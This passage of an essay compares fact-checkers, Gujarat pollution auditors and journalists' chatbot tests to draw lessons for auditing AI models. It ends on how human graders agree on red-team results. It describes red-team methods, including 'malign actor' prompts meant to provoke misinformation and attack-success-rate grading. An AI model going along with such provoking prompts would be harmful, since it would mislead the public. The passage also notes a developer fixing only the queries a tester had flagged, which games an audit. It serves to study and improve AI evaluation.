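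The 2016 debates contain examples of compound claims and predictions. Pence said that Indiana had cut taxes, made record investments in education and infrastructure, and would have $2 billion in the bank at the end of his term. If one part is wrong, readers can't tell which from a single rating for the sentence. Hillary Clinton said that, according to independent experts, Trump's tax plan would cost 3.5 million jobs. A fact-checker can establish whether experts forecast this, but not whether it would have happened.

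Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the two critics had generalised too far from anecdotes and offered no numbers to support some of their criticisms. She noted that her own study of campaign advertisements had found fact-checkers highly consistent. She also argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as some political deception is unambiguous.

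Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered Amazeen that fact-checkers could agree because they share a political bias as easily as because they share access to the truth. He said Amazeen had ignored disputes over what causes social and economic problems, and the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future. He saw a strong possibility that fact-checking was a "veiled continuation of politics by means of journalism".

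Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers can't prove accuracy. But he offers shared bias only as a possibility, which isn't evidence that it exists. Amazeen's best point is that many claims are clear enough to check, whatever one thinks about the hard cases. For example, Pelosi's remark about Trump's weight was wrong by about 80 pounds.

Fact-checkers can answer the criticism of compound claims and predictions by splitting a claim before rating it. AI auditors will need to do this constantly. A company might write that its model "resists misuse and will not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack". An auditor can test how the model responds to a given set of attacks, but the claim about risk is a forecast that depends on who uses the model and what other tools they have. The auditor can examine the reasoning and evidence behind the forecast but can't honestly call it true.

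### Telling bias apart from real differences

Suppose an organisation rates as false 60% of the Republican claims it checks and 40% of the Democratic ones. Republicans may have said more false things. The organisation may have picked the worst-looking Republican claims, or it may judge the same sort of claim more harshly when a Republican makes it. All three could be true at once, and analysing the published verdicts alone cannot separate them.

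An experiment can test whether fact-checkers judge the same statement more harshly when it comes from one party. Researchers would collect statements that a politician of either party could have made, randomly assign each a Republican's or a Democrat's name, and show each fact-checker one version. Because the assignment is random, a consistent difference in ratings must come from the name. This doesn't work for claims whose truth depends on the speaker, such as Trump's claim to have won environmental awards.

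To test for bias in which claims are checked, researchers would draw a random sample of all checkable statements from both parties' speeches and have people of differing politics rate them without knowing the speaker. The ratings would provide an estimate of how often each party makes false statements. Comparing them with the claims the organisation chose would show whether it was more likely to pick one party's false claims or to pass over its true ones. The work would be laborious, because raters would spend most of their time on dull statements that turn out to be true.

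No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have carried out either test on professional fact-checkers. The nearest evidence comes from Community Notes, where a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand reported in 2025 that, among posts the programme flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. Raters from one side could not easily have produced this gap, which suggests that at least some of the difference is real. However, volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, and the result applies to posts on X, not to the speeches and interviews that PolitiFact covers.

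In an AI audit, companies take the place of political parties. Graders who admire one developer and distrust another may judge the same borderline answer differently depending on whose model wrote it. An auditor can reduce this bias by removing names and mixing outputs from several companies' models, although graders may still recognize a model by its style. The company's identity cannot be hidden in interviews or when an auditor reads its internal records, but the auditor could at least disclose past jobs, investments and public statements about the company.

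Some biases are unrelated to politics or loyalty. People tend to look for evidence that supports their first impression, and to stay close to the first number or rating they see. The doctoral thesis *In Crowd Veritas* reviews such cognitive biases in fact-checking and tests for them in experiments, but its participants were online crowd workers, so its results may not apply to trained journalists. PolitiFact's panel would be a good place to test for the second bias, because the editors know the proposed rating before they vote.

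Money can also bias auditors without anyone deciding to lie. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. If they are right, telling auditors to be objective will achieve little.

### Meta and the fact-checkers it paid

In December 2016, Facebook, now Meta, started a programme in which outside fact-checkers rated Facebook posts, and it soon began paying them. The company required partners to hold IFCN certification. The fact-checkers chose the ratings, while Meta decided what to do about a post, such as showing it to fewer people. Meta also exempted politicians' own posts. The programme became a major source of income for many partners.

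In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end the programme in the United States and replace it with a system like Community Notes. He said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The American programme closed that April, while partners in other countries carried on.

Meta had published no test that could separate bias from real differences between the parties, so the closure is little evidence of whether Zuckerberg was right. It is better evidence of the fact-checkers' dependence on a single customer, which had set the scope of the work, excluded a politically awkward category and then cancelled the American contracts. An organisation that expects such treatment has a reason to avoid annoying the customer, though it would be hard to prove that any particular verdict changed.

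Meta's arrangement still created less of a conflict of interest than one in which speakers pay for checks of their own claims. Most posts came from Meta's users, so the company usually had no direct stake in whether a given post was true. An AI developer that hires an auditor has a stake in every finding. Researchers have measured the effects of this conflict among pollution auditors in India, who were hired by the companies they audited.

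### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat is a heavily industrialised state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules required audit teams to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200.

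Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
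2. They paid the auditor from a central fund. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

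The researchers scored an auditor's accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the college's for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the college readings to make pollutants comparable. They then averaged the results for water and air separately, and took the mean of those two averages.

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know anyone might check their work. The table compares the auditors' readings with the colleges' repeat measurements. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. The figures for all pollutants under the new rules are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

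| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. Under the new ones, they overstated it by about 5 points, a reduction of roughly 80%. The readings for airborne particles show how the auditors had been cheating. They mostly reported levels just within the legal limit and rarely reported very low ones, which might have attracted attention. If the factories had really been aiming for the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too, but they did not.

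In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, the firms still reported more pollution at the plants where they worked under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't due to better auditors choosing to work under those rules. The same firms were more honest when the plant couldn't replace them and someone might repeat their measurements.

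The factories also polluted less. A separate survey that the researchers arranged about six months after the last audits found that average pollution at plants under the new rules had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had the strongest reason to do so, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at least once at about a tenth of the plants.

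Duflo and colleagues introduced central payment together with random assignment, repeat checks and a much higher fee. The experiment therefore doesn't show that audits are more accurate when the money comes from a common fund, although Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence of this. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these changes, though they have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy bonuses helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee doesn't stop a factory from offering a bribe, random assignment fails if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements, and repeat checks do little if auditors can still win customers by being known for leniency.

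Even the full package did not end false reporting, and it lasted for only two years in one state. It also concerned quantities that anyone with the right instrument can measure, such as chimney emissions, whereas much of an AI audit is harder to repeat.

### Who should hire and pay AI auditors

AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors under both the White House accord and the Illinois act. Research in other industries gives good reason to worry about this arrangement. Raji and colleagues report that car owners who can choose an emissions tester pick lenient ones, and that stations that also sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain factory audits, inspectors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before.

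AI companies have already used this kind of control. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that examined the documentation of just one of its assessments. The auditor did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, and HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, helped decide which questions its auditors would ask. Evelyn Aswad (2026) raises the issue for frontier models in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asking whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

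There are serious arguments for letting developers choose and pay their auditors. It is quick, because nobody has to create a public fund or an agency to run it. The company that profits from the model bears the cost, although a levy on developers would achieve the same. A developer may also disclose more about its trade secrets and security flaws to an auditor it trusts. An auditor who returns every year learns how the company works. Raji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and expertise. The evidence on forcing companies to change auditors is mixed.

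Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks paid assessors can be credible under the right rules. She criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and state in their reports what they left out. She also warns that smaller developers won't be able to take part if assurance becomes too expensive.

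Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it would benefit from a system in which companies hire accredited assessors. Her proposals would still improve on the accord. But Gujarat already had certified auditors, a standard report format, limits on how long a firm could stay with a client and the threat of losing certification. Its auditors still invented readings, and nobody regularly repeated their measurements. Independent quality review is therefore the most important of Desai's safeguards, provided the reviewers rerun some of the tests and don't just read the paperwork.

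The conflict of interest could be worse in AI than it was in Gujarat, where an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If three audit firms shared the accord's six companies equally, each firm would lose half of this work by upsetting one client. Random assignment is also harder with so few auditors, because a draw from three firms changes little and some of them may have worked for the developer before. A regulator could still choose the auditor, let the developer object only on stated grounds such as a conflict of interest, and collect the fee.

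Repeat checks would be easier to introduce because they don't change who hires the auditor. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests, as in Gujarat, without the auditor knowing which ones. The regulator could also plant transcripts with harmful outputs and see whether the auditor reports them. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector notices.

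Bonuses for accuracy are riskier. In Gujarat, the bonuses rewarded auditors for matching an instrument reading. If an AI auditor earned more by matching a second team's opinion of whether a company's safety policy is adequate, the safest strategy would be to guess what the other team would say. A regulator should therefore limit such bonuses to results that have a right answer, such as those from the planted transcripts.

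## Tests of AI chatbots run by journalists and fact-checkers

Journalists audited AI systems before any law required it. The AI companies did not hire them for these tests, so they avoided the conflict of interest that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat, although some had other interests in the results. They mostly tested chatbots on the news, where reporters already know how to check whether an answer is correct.

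Three tests from 2025 attracted particular attention. In a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, journalists graded AI assistants' answers to news questions (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims, using a method described in its *AI False Claims Monitor*. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked AI search tools to identify the articles that quotations came from (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*).

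| | EBU and BBC | NewsGuard, August 2025 | Tow Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of test | May and June 2025 | August 2025 | February 2025 |
| Systems | Free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-5 | ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini |
| Questions | 30 news questions | 30 prompts about ten false claims | 200 article excerpts |
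| Responses | 2,709 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Raters per response | Apparently one, followed by a check | Not reported | Not reported |
| Raters blind to the model | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement between raters | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Headline result | 45% had a significant issue | 35% repeated a false claim | Over 60% were incorrect |

### How 271 journalists graded the news

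The EBU and BBC started with questions that audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They kept the 30 questions that the largest number of participating broadcasters had covered, regardless of difficulty. Twenty-two broadcasters put these questions to the four assistants in 14 languages. The broadcasters then hid the assistants' names and had 271 of their journalists grade the answers.

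The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. The options for each were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know", and the journalists had to describe any significant issue in writing. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They had to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

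Staff at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant issue and asked the original journalist about doubtful cases. This second check is good newsroom practice and could remove false alarms, but apart from sourcing problems, staff did not routinely look for errors the first journalist had missed. Like PolitiFact's editors, they knew the first rating, so their check doesn't measure independent agreement.

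The results suggest that the broadcasters may not have graded consistently. Each graded about 120 answers, and the share with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. If the true rate had been 45% everywhere, chance would have put nearly all the broadcasters between 36% and 54%. The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have graded more strictly. The EBU accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed, but it can't say how much because each broadcaster graded only its own set of answers. The BBC, NPR, Canada's CBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle all worked in English and could have graded some of each other's answers to check.

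The headline figure of 45% also combines very different faults. The published counts allow readers to separate them:

| Answers with significant issues | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, excluding quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the combined rate for the other three is about 34%.

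The journalists started each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible," which few ordinary users would do. Gemini often claimed to draw on the broadcaster's reporting without linking to any of it, and the EBU thinks the request may have prompted this. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which probably helped the assistants. The study is therefore better evidence of how assistants handle a named publisher's work than of how often they mislead the public.

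The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could have changed the headline figure considerably. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 2,100 questions drawn from the BBC's same-day reporting over two weeks. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, reports large regional differences and "acute fragility" when prompts were imperfect.

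The BBC had run an earlier test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that test to 37% in 2025. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It doesn't prove the assistants improved, because the BBC also switched from mostly paid versions to free ones and asked about fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance.

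ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have followed. In July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which still quoted the 45% figure, then more than a year old.

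### NewsGuard and the meaning of failure

In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed that China had sent cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Six repeated the false claim as fact. For its regular audits, NewsGuard takes ten false claims from its catalogue and asks about each in three ways. An "innocent user" asks whether the claim is true, a "leading prompt" assumes that it is, and a "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Analysts label each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. They also label a response misinformation if it repeats the claim and only urges caution.

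NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two August audits. The table adds the debunk rate and the share of answers given that were false, both calculated from the published figures.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False answers as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

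The chatbots repeated more false claims, but they also debunked more of them. Whether they got worse depends on how harmful a refusal is, and NewsGuard has been inconsistent about this. In its press release for the August edition, NewsGuard (2025) said that the "average fail rate" had doubled. Two weeks earlier, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had defined the fail rate as false claims plus non-responses. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

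In August 2026, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. They attributed the gap mainly to the Chinese chatbots' frequent refusals to discuss subjects Beijing considers sensitive. An auditor should report refusals separately from repeated falsehoods, because censorship, though a serious fault, does not do the same harm as repeating propaganda.

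NewsGuard's samples are too small to rank chatbots with similar scores. The Decoder lists the August 2025 rates of false answers as 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, or three and five of the 30 prompts given to each. Three false answers in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 26%, so Claude's lead over Gemini means very little. Perplexity's rise from no false answers to 14 in a year is too large to be chance, though the claims tested had also changed.

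The overall rate is also unstable because the audit's hundreds of responses concern only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot gets wrong adds ten percentage points. The fail rate in NewsGuard's audit dropped from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July, but because NewsGuard chooses fresh claims each time, readers can't tell whether the chatbots improved or the claims were easier.

Critics also say that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke errors. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real people ask loaded questions and propagandists use chatbots. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but it doesn't justify giving them two-thirds of the weight in the headline rate, since nobody knows how common they are in ordinary use. NewsGuard could avoid the argument by always giving a separate rate for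 each kind of prompt in its headline results.

### A disputed result, and how to check one

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the stories 33.55% of the time, gave no answer 18.22% of the time and debunked them the rest of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025). Some observers concluded that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with propaganda.

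Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own small test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found little evidence of grooming. They think chatbots sometimes cite Pravda sites because reliable outlets have published little on the subject. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* reports that only 5% of the responses in their test contained false claims, and that most references to Pravda sites were there to debunk them.

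The two teams ran different tests, so the gap between 33% and 5% doesn't show who is right. NewsGuard says that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will probably get different answers, because by then reporters have published debunkings and companies have updated their models. This is true, but NewsGuard could give the same explanation for any failed attempt to reproduce its results.

A second team can still check the grading in a chatbot audit, because only collecting the answers depends on the model staying the same. If NewsGuard published every answer with its label, outsiders could grade the answers again years later. NewsGuard gives prompts and examples to researchers on request, but general readers get much less. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a headline rate of over 28% for January. The public page for the May 2026 edition names the chatbots but gives no result,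 and readers have to fill in a form to get the full report.

### A clearer rating rule and a baseline

NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a better-designed test in July 2026. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they took 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, for a total of 180 answers. NPR then asked three things about each answer:

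1. Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

In the test NPR reported, each chatbot answer was graded on three yes-or-no questions. An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete fail, and any other as "muddled". About three-quarters of the answers were debunks. Having three separate questions would help a second reviewer see exactly where they disagreed with the first, but NPR doesn't report whether a second reviewer graded the answers.

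When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find any official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, which seems right, since many readers would have stopped before that point.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines, and this comparison is the test's main improvement on NewsGuard's usual audit. A search engine failed only if all the relevant results on its first page uncritically repeated the falsehood. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The comparison puts the chatbots' failure rate of about 25% in context, because users who avoided chatbots might have done worse.

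Google disagreed with the method. Its spokesperson said that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that some responses had already been updated. Microsoft's Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company. A developer can thus correct the answers a tester complains about without improving the system elsewhere. Auditors should therefore keep some questions secret, so that they can later test whether the improvement extends beyond the published examples.

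### Questions with known answers

The Tow Center's test required much less judgement. Its researchers drew ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and selected an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Graders only had to check whether a tool had found the right article, so two careful graders should rarely disagree.

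Even so, the six labels were not entirely clear, because two could apply to the same response. "Correct", "Correct but Incomplete", "Partially Incorrect", "Completely Incorrect" and "Not Provided" describe the answer, while "Crawler Blocked" describes the publisher's policy. Perplexity Pro, for example, correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts whose publishers had blocked it.

Perplexity answered 37% of the queries incorrectly, and Grok-3 answered 94% incorrectly. Of Grok-3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and it sometimes named the right article but invented the link. For a reader who wants to know where a quotation came from, an invented link to a correctly named article is a smaller failure than the wrong newspaper, but the 94% figure seems to include both.

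The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The test therefore shows that the AI tools failed at a task a search engine could do, but not how much better search engines are in general, because it excluded every excerpt on which Google failed. NPR's comparison was fairer because it did not select questions based on whether Google could answer them.

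The Tow Center ran each query once, and the researchers warn that a repeat would probably produce different outputs. In January 2026, according to CJR, the centre gave ChatGPT a prompt about the US attack on Caracas that the magazine Wired had used. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and CJR attributes the difference from Wired's result to ChatGPT's inconsistent use of web search. Asking each question several times would show how much of an error rate depends on this inconsistency. The Tow Center did publish its data and ask all the companies for comment. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the findings.

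### Panels of election officials

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news site Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought together more than 40 people to judge chatbots' answers to voters' questions. The group included AI researchers and state and local election officials, whose job is to know the right answers. Panels rated 130 answers, one each from GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral to 26 questions, for accuracy, harm, completeness and bias. A majority of the raters found about half of the answers inaccurate.

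A polling official can spot a wrong registration deadline that a general reporter might miss. However, a majority verdict hides any disagreement among the raters. Meta objected that the panels had tested Llama 2 through software for developers, while the public used its Meta AI assistant. The objection is fair with regard to voters' everyday experience, but other companies were building products on Llama 2.

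A more recent election test shows how much combining criteria can raise the reported failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

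### What the testers stood to gain

The broadcasters in the EBU study want more control over how AI companies use their work, and they want regulators to consider making that work easier to find. Evidence that assistants misuse their work helps their case. The journalists graded answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, but they could tell when an answer misrepresented their own employer. A reporter may be harsher about a false quotation from a colleague's article than about an error involving another outlet's site. The report also has no section for replies from the four AI companies.

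NewsGuard's interests are more directly commercial. It offers AI companies paid red-teaming and access to its database of false claims, so it may have customers among the companies it tests. It also promotes its own rival chatbot by saying that the leading AI models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time". That was the rate in August 2025, but a month earlier it was 20%. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that none of the ten companies in an earlier NewsGuard audit responded when invited to comment.

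None of this shows that the grades were wrong. Having people without the same interests grade some answers again could test them, and it need not take much extra work. In the EBU study, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers, or about ten each. If each had graded one more, chosen at random from a colleague's answers and with the first grade hidden, the EBU would have had a second grade for a tenth of the answers. It would also have needed to exchange some answers between newsrooms that work in the same language to find out whether some broadcasters graded more strictly than others.

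## How far human and model graders agree on red-team results

Red-team researchers collect second grades more often than the EBU did. Their results also depend on someone's judgement of whether an output is harmful or a safeguard has failed. Agreement between people on these decisions, measured by kappa and similar statistics, ranges from about −0.2 to 0.8.

### From a prompt to a failure rate

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe how a model responded to a request for fake news. It wrote a joke headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and noted that the story was false. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how the red team has set up its test:

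1. The team chooses the prompts, usually requests that the model ought to refuse.
2. The model produces one output for each prompt, or many.
3. A written rubric defines harm. It may cover every answer that isn't a refusal, or only answers that could plausibly hurt someone.
4. A grader applies the rubric. This can be a person, a model judge or a simple program that searches for phrases of refusal.
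5. If the grader gives scores, the team sets a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a failure.
6. The team divides the failures by the number of prompts. Researchers usually call the result the attack success rate, and it is the model's failure rate.

The phrase-searching program would count the pizza headline as a failure because the model didn't refuse, but a person might pass it because nobody would believe the story. The two grades follow different rubrics, so neither is a mistake.

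Many researchers never write the rubric down. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 academic red-team papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to their model judge.

### Anthropic's reviewers and the DICES dataset

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published one of the first large red-team datasets with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, and they made 38,961 attempts. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4.

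Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. So some of the disagreement came from small differences in degree, and some from attackers rating their own work differently than the reviewers did. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers could always tell a dangerous answer from a useless one, for example when a model gave instructions involving weapons or chemistry.

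*DICES Dataset* (2023) collected many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation, recorded the raters' gender, age and ethnic group, and kept the spread of ratings instead of reducing it to one label. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset showed that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. An auditor who hires graders from one background may therefore get high agreement partly by leaving out people who would have disagreed.

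### Two groups of experts, two very different results

Experts might be expected to agree better than crowdworkers. Two studies of mental-health advice from chatbots point in opposite directions.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six licensed clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations, in which one model played a person seeking support and another answered. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. The clinicians first trained together and used a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. All three gave the same rating on a four-option scale in 336 of 450 cases (75%).

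When they disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the opposite ends of the scale. The rubric probably contributes to this because the worst fault determines the rating, so a clinician who notices one missing crisis resource can move a response from the top to the bottom.

Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 single responses from four models on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings but still agreed little, with an overall alpha of 0.15. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

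Agreement was lowest on the scale for whether a response made the limits of AI clear, where alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the second rated 4.

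### Noise or a difference in values

Bentley and colleagues' result supports the view that disagreement is mostly noise, which training and clearer rubrics can reduce. They want to clarify their definitions further where the clinicians still disagreed. Jafari and colleagues think that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible views of good care, which training would not reconcile. On this view, if one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another gives a 2, an auditor should report both scores, because the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

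The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question. Bentley's clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback on their agreement as they worked. Jafari's team chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations. The clinicians also saw whole conversations, while the psychiatrists saw single responses. Giving the psychiatrists the clinicians' form would be a useful next experiment.

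Jafari and colleagues are right that the psychiatrists' dispute concerned values, but an auditor could still make it much smaller. Both psychiatrists could presumably have agreed on whether a response includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and on whether it includes a recommendation to seek professional help. The auditor can ask those two questions separately and specify the required answers in the written standard. Somebody still has to make the value judgement, but readers can then see it in the rubric and object to it. High agreement under such a rubric shows that the graders followed the rule, but isn't evidence that the rule is good.

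An auditor can also test for noise by asking graders to rate some outputs again a few weeks later. Careless graders will contradict their own earlier ratings, while graders with different values will mostly repeat them. The stricter psychiatrist's 332 identical ratings look much more like a firm standard than carelessness.

### Red-team graders and fact-checkers compared

Other groups of raters have agreed about as well as Bentley's clinicians. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether 90 model responses broke a given rule, and their kappa was 0.76. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses to one another's prompts, and their alpha was 0.80.

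| Raters | Material | Steps or options | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | 360 responses | 5 | 0.15 |
| Attackers and reviewers (Ganguli and colleagues) | 1,000 conversations | 5 | 0.32 |
| Three freelance fact-checkers | 207 articles | 4 | 0.38 |
| PolitiFact and The Washington Post | 77 claims | 5 | 0.47 |
| Reviewers only (Ganguli and colleagues) | 1,000 conversations | 2 | 0.55 |
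| Annotators (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 90 responses | 2 | 0.76 |
| Clinicians (Bentley and colleagues) | 90 conversations | 4 | 0.77 |
| Red-teamers (*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*) | Responses from four models | 5 | 0.80 |

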